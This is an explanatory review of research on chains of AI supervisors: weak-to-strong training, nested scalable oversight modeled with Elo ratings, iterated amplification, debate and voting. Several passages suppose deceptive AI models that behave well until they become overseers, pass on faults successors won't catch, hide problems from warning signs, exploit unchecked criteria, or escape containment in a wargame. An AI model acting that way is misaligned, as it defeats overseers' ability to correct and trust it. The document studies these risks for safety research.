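Very small steps have another disadvantage, since a student can learn little from a teacher that knows the same things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports 180 training runs with 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. Students gained more on tasks where their answers differed more from their supervisor's.

Measuring this takes some care, because two accurate models agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. The simplest version of the measure is

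$$\frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. Two models with 90% accuracy and unrelated mistakes would agree on 82% of questions. If they instead agree on 91%, the measure is 0.5. The paper's version also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are.

The chess results of 2023, in which PGR was highest when the two models were close in size, don't necessarily conflict with this. PGR is a share of the gap between the supervisor's score and the student's ceiling, so a high PGR can be a small gain when the gap is small. If the gap is 5 points, a PGR of 0.4 adds 2 points. The 12 pairs of models were also tested in separate one-step experiments, so the results don't show what size of step is best in a chain.

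The paper also found that the mistakes of widely used language models become more similar as the models become more capable. If that holds for the models in a chain, the upper steps would have fewer differences to exploit, and $c$ would fall there for another reason.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a related result for tasks where the answer is a number. They call the average squared difference between the trained student and its supervisor the misfit. Under their assumptions,

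$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. A student that reproduces its supervisor perfectly has a misfit of zero, so the theorem guarantees it no improvement. In experiments, the actual improvement was close to the misfit.

Applying the inequality at each step of a chain shows that the error can never rise and that the total reduction is at least the sum of the misfits. This requires that every student be able to represent the correct answers exactly with some choice of settings. It also requires that the possible students form a convex set, meaning that any average of two of them is another possible student. The set is convex when finetuning adjusts only the last layer of a network.

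The first requirement is hard to meet in a chain, because the intermediate models are chosen for being less capable than the last one. A second theorem by Charikar and colleagues covers students that can only approximate the correct answers from a limited number of examples. It adds error terms, which would apply at every step of a chain. If the steps are small, the misfits may be small too, so the added terms could easily outweigh them.

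### Biased labels and too many labels

More data cannot correct a systematic bias in the labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a mathematical model where the student combines what it already knows with labels from a biased supervisor. Random errors average out as the number of examples grows, but the bias remains. The estimator is therefore statistically inconsistent, meaning that it doesn't converge on the correct answer even with unlimited data.

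Somerstep and colleagues analyze one step and mention chains as another form of this training. Their theorem implies that a developer can't make up for biased labels by collecting more of them at each step. It doesn't rule out improvement along a chain, since a student can be better than its supervisor without converging on the truth. They also prove that refinement, in which the strong model rewrites the weak model's answers, has its own remaining error.

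The training methods cause the limit, because the data contain enough information to do better. The paper describes an idealized procedure that estimates how the supervisor distorts its answers and reverses the distortion. It converges on the correct answer in the paper's model, but the researchers say it may be impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

Extra labels can even do harm. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* includes a simple case where the teacher and the student are linear models with the same number of adjustable weights, $p$. The student trains until it fits $m$ of the teacher's labels exactly. If $m$ is at least $p$, the labels determine every weight, and the student becomes an exact copy of the teacher. With fewer labels, the student can learn only part of what the teacher learned. The student then outperforms the teacher if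 the missing part contains more error than useful signal, which depends on the data and on how noisy the teacher's own training labels were.

A larger student can have the same problem. In the paper's second case, the student has more random features than its teacher. If labels are the scarcer resource, too many of them still eliminate the student's advantage. If the student's features are scarcer, additional labels are harmless or useful, but the student improves on its teacher only if it is wide enough.

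Repeating such a step would remove more of the error but also more of the useful signal. Suppose each student keeps, on average, 90% of a strong, useful pattern and 50% of a weak pattern that is mostly error. After three steps with fresh examples, 73% of the useful pattern and 12.5% of the error would remain. A few more steps would remove nearly all of the error, but also half of what the first teacher got right.

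Language models have far more adjustable weights than a chain has labels, so we can infer little about them from the exact threshold for linear models. But the best number of labels probably varies with the student and the teacher. Burns et al. and Uzunoğlu et al. trained every student in their chess chains, regardless of size, on 50,000 puzzles, though the best number could well have differed at each step.

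## A model in which every overseer must succeed

The mathematics so far assumes an honest student, which may copy a mistake but never tries to deceive its supervisor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, study a trusted model overseeing a stronger one that is working against it. If the overseer wins, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on. They call this nested scalable oversight, after the general term for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Each step passes on trust rather than labels, and a single failure ends the chain.

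### From ratings to a chance of success

The model uses Elo ratings, which chess players know well. Each player has a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts who will win. If the overseer has rating $G$ and its opponent has rating $H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(H-G)/400}}$$

With equal ratings the chance is 50%. It falls to 24% if the opponent is 200 points ahead, and to 9% at 400 points.

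Every model has a general rating for its overall ability and, for each oversight game, one rating as overseer and one as opponent. Engels and colleagues assume that a model's game rating stays flat while the model is too weak to play properly, then rises in a straight line with general ability, then flattens again once extra ability no longer helps. The slope of the line is the number of points a model's game rating gains for each point of general rating.

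To oversee a distant target in $n$ steps, the designer divides the general gap into $n$ equal parts. Every overseer has to win, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step:

$$P_n = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

In one of the paper's examples, both slopes are 1. The target's general rating is 500 points above the first overseer's (the general gap), and its rating as an opponent is 300 points above the first overseer's rating in the game (the domain gap). Since 300 is less than 500, the game favors the overseer. Against an opponent of the same general ability, it would have a lead of 200 points. A step that crosses a general gap of $500/n$ uses up some or all of that lead, so

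$$P_n = \left(1+10^{(500/n\,-\,200)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

| Steps | General gap per step | Chance of success per step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 250 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 167 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 125 | 61% | 14% |

The chain is most likely to succeed with two steps. Smaller gaps make each step more likely to succeed, but each added step is another chance to fail. Even an extremely small step would succeed only 76% of the time, the success rate that a 200-point lead gives. With ten steps, the whole chain has a 3% chance of succeeding.

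### When more steps help

If neither side has an advantage at equal ability, dividing the gap lowers the chance of success. One step across 400 points succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 24% of the time, and both succeed 6% of the time. Engels and colleagues prove that with both slopes at 1, a single step is always best when the general and domain gaps are equal. Their numerical results suggest the same when the domain gap is larger.

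At the other extreme, when the game is very easy for the overseer, the best number of steps approaches

$$\frac{\text{general gap}\times\ln 10}{400}$$

or about one step for every 174 points. A chain can then help a great deal. With a general gap of 2,000 and a domain gap of 500, the formula gives 5% for one step and 90% for two. But this requires a game in which the overseer starts 1,500 points ahead of an equally able opponent and would almost never lose to it.

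Engels and colleagues find that, across different games, a larger general gap makes oversight easier if the domain gap stays the same. But within one game, a stronger target usually widens both gaps, and success becomes less likely. In the game from the table, a target 1,000 points above the first overseer would call for four steps, with about a 3% chance that all four succeed.

The best number of steps also depends on the slopes. If overseers gain more from general ability than opponents do, the upper steps get easier, and the best number of steps grows with the gap. If opponents gain more, a long chain eventually reaches a level where overseers are at a disadvantage, and one step is best again.

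### Estimates for four games

Engels and colleagues had 14 language models play four games against one another. They then used lines fitted to the results to calculate how well a chain of overseers would do across a gap of 400 points in general capability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success | Who gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% | Overseer |
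| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Code review | Spot a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargame | Contain an AI in a role-played escape | 9.4% | Overseer |

Debate looks much better than the other games mainly because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. Debate's estimate of 51.7% is barely better than chance.

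The figures are extrapolations. The general ratings of the 14 models ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, so the widest gap between any two was 274 points. Engels and colleagues assumed that the lines continue without flattening. They had the models play only single steps and calculated the results for chains. In their blog post *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, they add that success in these games falls quickly toward zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points.

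These numbers cannot be compared with results from real use. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), nobody has documented a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The biggest assumption is that every stronger model is an adversary. The researchers told the models to act as adversaries but did not train them to, so a model trained to deceive might do better. On the other hand, a developer's next model may not be hostile. Suppose, in the worked example, that each new model has an independent 10% chance of being an adversary and that oversight always succeeds when the model isn't one. One step then succeeds 92% of the time and two steps succeed 89% of the time. Two steps are no longer best, because the intermediate model might also be hostile.

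*Thinking Out Loud* (2026) builds on this work by studying whether stronger models exploit weaker ones in negotiations, and it monitors the models' written reasoning for deception. This could help replace the assumption with a measured rate, although the study covers pairs of models rather than chains.

The model also assumes that once an overseer wins, its former opponent will work loyally and at full ability as the next overseer. None of the games tests this assumption. Catching an AI model in a game of Mafia doesn't make it trustworthy, and a real developer would have to retrain or replace it before using it as an overseer.

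In the newsletter *Import AI 411*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results slightly reassuring. Clark thinks weaker systems can supervise stronger ones if they are not too far behind and the stronger ones can act only at a limited rate. For example, a dull guard might manage a genius if the guard gets 100 actions for every one of the genius's. This is another plausible way to improve a step, but the paper did not measure it. The formula has no term for the number of actions, and in the wargame both sides submitted five per turn.

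**Independent steps.** Multiplying the chances is correct only if success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other, in ways that could make errors better or worse. If overseers tend to succeed or fail together, the chance that all of them succeed is higher than the product. For two steps that each have a 43% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 18% if they are independent and 43% if they always have the same outcome.

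Shared weaknesses reduce the benefit of putting several overseers at each step, because a second overseer is less likely to notice what the first one missed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine AI judges provided only about as much evidence as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and using different model families did not eliminate the shared errors.

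Similarity between models may also weaken the claim that a smaller gap always makes a step safer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Neighboring models in a chain could easily be this similar, particularly if one developer built them all.

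The formula leaves out second attempts. Suppose instead that developers notice half of all failures and repeat the step with a fresh model, which has the same chance of success. The two-step chain in the worked example then succeeds 36% of the time instead of 18%. The low estimates therefore depend heavily on failures going unnoticed.

However, repeated attempts may not be equally good. If developers keep training until the overseer stops objecting, the model may only learn to hide the problem. A commenter on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, an essay by the safety researcher Joshua Clymer, argues that developers mostly could not tell this apart from real progress. Others reply that a warning sign is more useful for choosing between training methods than as a target to train against, because choosing between methods puts much less pressure on a model to evade the warning sign.

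**Even spacing.** When the slopes are equal, equal steps give the highest chance of success, so assuming them can make the chain look better than it would be in practice, where the only models available are those developers have built. If the only available intermediate model divides the 500-point gap into 400 and 100, the chance of success falls from 18% to 15%, about the same as with no intermediate model. When the slopes differ, unequal steps can do slightly better than equal ones, so some of the estimates for the four games may be a little low.

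**Chat ratings as a measure of ability.** The general ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies tested many private versions of their models there and published only the best scores. Meta, for example, tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are imperfect and may partly reflect how well a model's style suits people.

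The problem persists in recent ratings. On November 22, 2026, the site, now called Arena (2026), rated Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,503 and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 at 1,502 for "everyday chat". The general gap between them on this scale is practically zero, however much they differ in their ability to deceive or detect deception. The research group Epoch AI has an alternative capability index, which rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Plotting the same games against such an index would change the slopes and perhaps the recommended number of steps, but not the win rates between models that actually played each other.

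### All-or-nothing failure and gradual error

One bad step doesn't necessarily ruin a label chain, because later students can correct some of the mistakes they inherit. In the earlier example, a chain that starts with 10% wrong labels has an error rate just under 14% after ten steps, and the rate levels off at 14%. In the nested model, if each of ten overseers has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all of them succeed is only 35%. The 14% is a share of wrong answers and the 35% is the chance of keeping control, so a designer who confused the two could badly misjudge the risk.

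A model of gradual error fits honest mistakes better. If a student misunderstands some chess positions, later students may copy the error, but no student in the chain has an incentive to preserve it.

The assumption that every overseer must succeed is closer to the truth when a model is deliberately deceptive. A model that behaves well until it becomes the overseer can choose which faults to pass on, and it has a reason to pick ones that its successor won't correct. But multiplying the overseers' probabilities of success is still too pessimistic if people or other models can later discover the deception and undo it.

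The same disagreement appears in the discussion of Clymer's essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, compared the plan to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. Clymer agreed that the people at the start could not control the systems at the end, but hopes that each model can make sure its successor is not faking good behavior, and can then trust it to do the same for the next. Clymer compares small lapses to nudging a ball in a bowl, which rolls back unless the push is too hard. Clymer doesn't know whether models could correct themselves this way, and considers preventing deception at the start the main problem left for people.

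Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) describes a similar idea, a "Basin of Good Deference" in which AIs that are imperfect but good enough make their successors better. Its author tentatively gives a chance above 90% that such AIs would manage the risks, given a good start and a modest lead over rivals. But the essay mostly assumes that the first AIs are not scheming, so this high estimate does not contradict the low ones from Engels and colleagues, who assume an adversary at every step.

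A label chain could contain both kinds of failure. A deceptive teacher might label chess puzzles correctly because people can check them, and introduce errors only on tasks without an answer key, so PGR on the puzzles would look excellent. The chess chains of 2023 and 2026 had no such teacher, so their results cover only honest mistakes. Engels and colleagues suggest treating finetuning on weak labels as another game and calculating ratings for it, but leave this to future work.

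## How supervision chains relate to iterated amplification

The idea of reaching a capable AI system through a series of overseers predates these experiments. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described it in a December 2014 essay that was republished in 2018. The essay is about approval-directed agents, which choose whatever action they expect their overseer to rate highest after careful thought. Such an agent works best with a very smart overseer, and Christiano suggested producing that overseer in stages. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one, which can then oversee one that is smarter still.

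In Christiano's illustration of this approval-directed bootstrapping, a person named Hugh rates the actions of an AI named Arthur. While deciding on a rating, Hugh can ask another copy of Arthur for advice. As Arthur learns, Hugh becomes a better overseer, and Arthur then learns from Hugh's better ratings.

Later research developed the two parts of this proposal separately. The chains of 2023 and 2026 use a series of increasingly capable models, but their supervisors label each example without extra time or help. Iterated amplification gives supervisors that extra time or help and can use a single model throughout.

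### Iterated amplification step by step

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, designed iterated amplification for tasks that nobody can do or judge unaided. One of their examples is deciding which of two designs for a public transit system is better. People's judgments may be far from the best possible, and it takes about ten years to see how a design works out. The method goes as follows:

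1. A person splits the question into smaller ones, such as which design would be more useful, which would cost less and what could go wrong with each.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person weighs these answers and decides between the designs.
4. Researchers train the model to give the person's final answer directly, without the smaller questions.
5. The improved model replaces the old one, and the process starts again.

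The first three steps make up the amplification. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses $\text{Amp}(M)$ to mean a person who answers questions with the help of a model $M$. Training then brings $M$'s answers closer to those of $\text{Amp}(M)$, which improves whenever $M$ does.

At first the model answers at random, so it learns only what the person can answer without its help, such as how many people ride a certain bus today. Once the model can supply such facts, the person can use them to forecast how crowded each design would be, and the model learns to make that forecast too. Much later, it can compare the usefulness of the two designs in a single step, which gives the person part of what they need to answer the original question.

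If all goes well, the final model approximates an enormous team of people who delegate questions to one another. If each person splits their question into three, a team with ten levels below the person at the top has 59,049 people on the bottom level. The model learns to predict the team's answer without running this hierarchy, possibly by a completely different method.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems. In one of them, a table sends each of 64 items to another item, and the model has to work out where an item ends up after as many as 63 moves. A question about 40 moves splits into two questions about 20 moves each. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as with ordinary training on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples with answers, whereas amplification needed 6,000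 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question and combine the results.

A hand-written program split up the questions in place of a person, and simple lookups in the table always returned the right result. The experiment therefore shows that training toward a moving target can be stable. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it did not test whether people can split up questions like the one about transit.

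### Where the added ability comes from

A supervision chain would handle the transit question without splitting it. Each model would judge whole designs and pass its verdicts to the next model as labels. If the last model judged designs better than the first, it would be because it had learned more about cities, budgets and trains in pretraining, and the labels had led it to use this knowledge.

In an essay also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski (2025) describes weak-to-strong training as iterated amplification without the amplification step. Demski thinks of it as "reverse distillation", because distillation usually means training a small model to imitate a large one. Amplification makes the labels better than the model's own answers, so the student only has to preserve the improvement. Without that step, the labels are just the weak model's own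 answers, and any improvement has to come from the student.

The two methods therefore suit different tasks. A chain relies on latent knowledge, meaning that the student already knows most of what the answer depends on, so it would be of little use for a new kind of vehicle that no model had read about. Amplification might still estimate the vehicle's capacity and cost from its parts, but it works only on questions that people can split into smaller ones. If a design works only because of the way its timetable, fares and street layout fit together, people who each study one of these may all fail to see why it works. Hubinger similarly worries that a large team of people answering small questions might be unable to reproduce flashes of insight.

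Christiano and colleagues consider their requirement fairly weak, because the work doesn't have to be split efficiently. Even if ten copies of a model do only slightly better together than one does alone, their joint answer is still worth learning from. The copies can also work one after another, and researchers don't have to manage rivalries among them as they might with human coworkers.

Burns and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2023. They classed amplification as a form of scalable oversight, whose methods usually rely on some helpful feature of the task. For example, people may be able to split the task up, or to check an answer more easily than they can produce one. Weak-to-strong training, by contrast, is meant for tasks that people can't supervise reliably.

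### How faithfully the student should copy

In iterated amplification, the student should imitate the amplified overseer exactly, because the overseer has done work that the student could not do alone. In a supervision chain, however, the weak supervisor makes mistakes that the student might avoid. A student that imitates it exactly repeats those mistakes, which gives a PGR of zero.

A technique that helps one method can thus hurt the other. The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues trains the student on a mix of the supervisor's label and the student's own answer. Suppose the amplified overseer has studied costs and risks and gives a 90% probability that the first transit design is better, while the student, judging at a glance, prefers the second. If the student's answer counts for 75% of the target, the target for the first design is only 22.5%. Training would then teach the student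 to keep its first impression instead of learning from the overseer's analysis.

Each method also has to preserve something different from one step to the next. In iterated amplification, the only definition of a good transit system is the person's judgment about how to weigh, say, a faster commute against a demolished neighborhood, and every round of imitation has to preserve that judgment. In a chain, the labels have to make clear what the task is. A student could take them to mean "choose the design that voters would like" instead of "choose the design that would serve residents best", and then teach its successor the wrong task.

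*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposes recursive reward modeling, which does not use imitation. A user first trains a simple agent by rating its results. That agent then helps the user rate the results of a more capable agent, and so on. For transit, the first agent might check cost estimates while the second designs whole networks. The second agent could find a design that neither the user nor the first agent would have thought of, as long as they can recognize that it is good.

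Leike and colleagues describe this as iterated amplification with reward modeling in place of imitation. One weakness is that the new agent can exploit anything the user forgets to check. For example, if nobody asks about noise, the agent may save money by choosing very loud trains. Leike and colleagues also left open whether one agent's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next or whether training could dampen them. The error calculations for supervision chains are meant to answer this question.

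### Reliability amplification

Splitting a question into smaller ones creates more chances for error. If any of ten smaller answers can ruin the result and each has a 1% chance of doing so, the final answer is wrong almost 10% of the time. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their toy problems. At each level of difficulty, the amplified system was slightly less accurate than the model was on problems one level easier, because it needed several correct answers at once.

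Christiano had proposed a remedy in 2016. In reliability amplification, three copies of an agent discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and then they vote on which proposals are acceptable. The simplest version is a majority vote. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of choosing the worse transit design, and the copies err independently. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong:

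$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. A majority of three such majorities would be wrong about 0.2% of the time. Christiano's plan was to alternate the two kinds of amplification, so that one adds ability and the other restores lost reliability.

Voting doesn't reduce errors that the copies share. If they all learned from surveys that left out night-shift workers, they may all prefer the same bad design. If every copy gets the same 5% of questions wrong, and independent mistakes on the rest bring each copy's error rate to 10%, a vote of three is wrong 5.8% of the time. Adding more copies can't bring that below 5%. On questions that a copy usually gets wrong, voting increases errors. A vote of three turns a 60% error rate into 65%. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Christiano compares a chance failure to an urge to do something terrible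 that strikes one copy on one day in a million. A large group can outvote that copy, but voting doesn't help if the situation itself makes most of the copies fail.

The vote count must also be fairly reliable. Evans and Schulman (2003) give the formula for a problem John von Neumann studied, in which unreliable circuits take a majority of three signals. If the circuit that counts the votes fails at least one time in six, the majority is less reliable than a single signal. With copies that err 10% of the time, voting stops helping if the count fails about 8% of the time. Deciding which of three long transit plans is acceptable takes more judgment than counting votes, so an 8% failure rate is plausible. Christiano also noted that honest copies with different good plans may be unable to agree on one, and that a much smarter dishonest copy could sway the others.

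A designer could add voting to a supervision chain by training several supervisors at each step. Voting would mostly cancel their scattered mistakes, but not the mistakes they all inherited from an earlier supervisor. A good student model tends to ignore scattered mistakes during training anyway, so voting may be unnecessary.

This explanation fits an experiment by Sang, Wang and colleagues in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024). They trained 17 copies of the smallest GPT-2 model on different samples of science exam questions and used their combined answers as labels. Combining the answers raised the accuracy of the labels from 66.1% to 68.9%, but the largest student got 68.2% right with or without it. With seven copies of a medium-sized GPT-2, the labels improved by 2.0 points and the largest student by 0.8. Sang and colleagues suspect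 that the gap between the small teacher and the large student was too wide, which is also possible.

Other ways of combining weak models may do better. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2024) combines several weak models token by token as they write their answers, and reports significant improvements on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

### Whether small imperfections stay small

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a detailed challenge to iterated amplification in 2018, and Christiano replied point by point. Yudkowsky liked that a model that imitated a decent person exactly would share that person's good intentions, which is not true of a model that merely learns to earn the person's approval.

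Real imitation is inexact, though, and Yudkowsky asked how quickly the guarantee would weaken as the copy got worse. The answer depends on how the copy is inexact. A model just like Christiano but with an IQ 5 points lower would probably be safe. A model whose text differs only slightly from the person's may not be, because a clever system could hide something harmful in a small difference. A model that people can't tell apart from the person could still do any harm that people can't detect. Amplification also requires imitations of teams of imitations, so there would be many places where small flaws could matter.

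Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is unrealistic and that the plan can't depend on it. He thinks harmful aims result from particular pressures in training, rather than appearing at random whenever a copy is imperfect. The plan is to begin with weak agents free of these pressures, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing the pressures, and repeat. The imitations could then make plenty of mistakes, and even be rather incompetent, without developing harmful aims.

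Christiano's reply also relies on informed oversight, which would give a smarter overseer insight into how the weaker agent reasons, and on techniques to reduce the risk of rare but disastrous behavior. Both problems were unsolved, so the reply is more a research program than an answer. Christiano said that convincing evidence that either was impossible to solve would largely settle the matter against the plan.

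In another exchange, Christiano argued that a step-by-step approach keeps the gap small between the smartest system people can trust and the one they are training. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, guessed Yudkowsky would reply that a trustworthy AI with an IQ of 199 would help a lot in building one with an IQ of 200, but that nobody knows how to get the first one. On this view, even a fairly dumb trustworthy AI may require a learning process powerful enough to produce dangerous aims. The objection applies equally to a supervision chain, where a deceptive model near the bottom would choose the labels for the next one.

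Yudkowsky's other main objection is that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning as a whole. He considered agents that each work for one day, know arithmetic and can just about learn algebra in that time. He doubted that any number of them could invent an advanced optimization method based on calculus unless they followed instructions they didn't understand, and then their good intentions would not influence how anyone used the method. Christiano saw this as a disagreement about how far people can split up intellectual work, and hoped to settle it by experiment.

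This objection does not apply to supervision chains, since every supervisor sees the whole question. But chains lack a safeguard that amplification can include. In one version that Hubinger describes, a person working with the current model inspects it for deception whenever the imitation target changes. This overseer is then at least as capable as anything the model learned to imitate, although the model might still become stronger than that and hide its deception. In a chain, the supervisor is weaker than its student by design, so the student would be even harder to inspect.

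Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who has always doubted that iterated amplification would work very well, argued in 2026 that the idea of approval-directed agents is worth keeping without it. He compares these agents to a person who takes pride in honesty because an admired friend values it. The person could trick the friend into approving later, but rejects that plan because they imagine the friend disapproving of it now. An AI that judged its plans by its overseer's present approval would likewise have no reason to manipulate the overseer into approving later.

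Byrnes names two difficulties. The AI needs a learned stand-in for its overseer, and that stand-in may differ from the real person. The overseer may also be unable to judge a plan that involves unfamiliar science. Amplification was supposed to help with both, and Byrnes offers no replacement. A supervision chain wouldn't provide one either, because a larger model that judges plans on the overseer's behalf is also a learned stand-in.

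### An amplified overseer at each step

The two methods can work together. In a combined chain, copies of $M_1$ would split up each transit question, answer the parts and combine the results into a label. The larger model $M_2$ would train on these labels, and copies of $M_2$ would then label examples for $M_3$ in the same way. Each step would add more thinking, through the copies, and more pretraining, through the larger model.

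Radhakrishnan, Shlegeris and colleagues proposed one such step in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A person splits a task among copies of a weaker model, and a stronger model learns to imitate the whole team. They suggest adding random noise to the labels, in the hope that the stronger model learns something more robust than a simulation of the team. They think researchers should freely combine scalable oversight with weak-to-strong generalization and also test the two against each other.

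They also explained why hardly anyone had done so. Weak-to-strong training experiments were most interesting when the gap between the models was wide, but a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 was far too weak to take part in a debate or use an assistant's advice.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team at the time, listed several combinations the same month in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. In one, an AI assistant helps people compare responses, and a strong reward model learns from their comparisons by weak-to-strong training. In another, models split a task until it can't be split further, and a reward model trained the same way judges the smallest pieces.

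Leike was uneasy about relying on weak-to-strong training for answers that nobody can check, and called this a "leap of faith". A very capable model might detect that people were relying on it in this way and act against them then. Leike preferred to use the method as a second opinion on a model trained with scalable oversight.

In the essay, Leike also roughly estimated how far the methods could reach. His target, which he called an educated guess, was a model with up to 10,000 times the effective pretraining computation of a human-level one. Simple weak-to-strong training might cover a factor of 10, and the fact that judging work is easier than producing it might cover another 10 to 100. Scalable oversight or other techniques would have to cover the remaining factor of 10 to 100.

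Sang and colleagues tried a single combined step in 2024. A chat model with 1.8 billion parameters judged whether answers to science questions were correct, and a student with 7 billion parameters trained on its judgments. In the assisted versions, a copy of the 7-billion-parameter model that had not been trained on these judgments first wrote background notes on each question, or two copies argued for and against the answer.

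| How the small model produced its labels | Accuracy of labels | Accuracy of student |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| With background notes | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| With background notes, 11 runs combined | 76.8% | 85.1% |
| After three rounds of debate | 66.7% | 82.2% |

The notes improved the labels by 7.3 points but the student by only 2.2. This makes sense because the notes came from the same pretrained model as the student, which already had that knowledge. Even without assistance, the student did 15 points better than its labels. Iterated amplification instead uses copies of the supervisor, which would add less knowledge than a copy of the student but would be safer, because a deceptive student could use its notes to influence its own training labels.

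Debate made the labels slightly worse. In one case, the small model correctly rejected "hydrogen" as the thing organic chemistry studies, but accepted it after reading the two arguments. The debaters hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so this was a weak test. Sang and colleagues also proposed repeating weak-to-strong training with a new, stronger supervisor in each generation, but didn't test that.

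Recent models benefit more from debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a weaker model judge a stronger model's solutions to programming and logic problems. In debates, a critic (another instance of the stronger model) first said whether it agreed with the solution. In three of five model pairs, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only from the model that wrote the solution. The score gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions, which would be valuable in training because a student model would learn from any mistakes the judge accepted. However, the experiment did not train a student on the judge's labels.

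A single critique was enough, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports an exception for a judge that could not reason before its verdict and was limited to fewer than 50 words. An additional reply from the first debater made this judge's judgments more stable during training and the trained model more accurate, but it did not help a normal judge.

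In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's claims instead of checking them. This could be a problem for a chain with small steps, where neighboring models have similar abilities. But the size of the ability gap doesn't reliably predict whether a critic will help. The pair with the smallest difference in problem-solving ability (73.7% against 65.2% on programming problems) benefited, while a pair with 65.2% and 52.0% did not. Before adding a critic to a step, a designer would need to test whether it spots errors better than the supervisor does, using problems with known answers.

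## Whether results from model chains carry over to human supervisors

In every chain so far, the first supervisor was a small model, and the researchers could score the last model's answers. In the intended use, a person supplies the first labels, and nobody can score the last model's answers. Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why weak-to-strong training might work less well in that setting than in their experiments.

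### Two differences between a small model and a person

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) calls the first difference imitation saliency. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so a future model will probably be very good at predicting a person's answers, including the mistakes. If a person labels its training examples, the rule "answer as this person would" fits the labels perfectly, and the model has already learned it. The student models in the 2023 experiments lacked this shortcut because they hadn't been pretrained to predict the answers of a small finetuned model.

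This casts doubt on an encouraging result from those experiments, that larger students copied their supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones did. With a human supervisor the trend could reverse, because larger models are better at predicting people. Even in the 2023 experiments, students in many cases agreed with their supervisor noticeably more often than it was right, which is only possible if they copied some of its errors.

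The second difference is pretraining leakage. One of the language datasets, SciQ, contains simple science questions, and GPT-4's pretraining data very likely included similar questions with their answers, so the weak labels only had to bring out what people had already written down. A model more capable than any person would have some knowledge from its own reasoning or from trial and error, which may be harder to bring out.

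The image experiment with AlexNet partly addresses this. The two newer models had learned from images alone, without category labels, and they still beat AlexNet by about 4 and 8 percentage points. So a student can benefit from weak labels without having seen the answers in pretraining. But people can recognize the objects in those photos, so the experiment did not involve knowledge beyond human ability.

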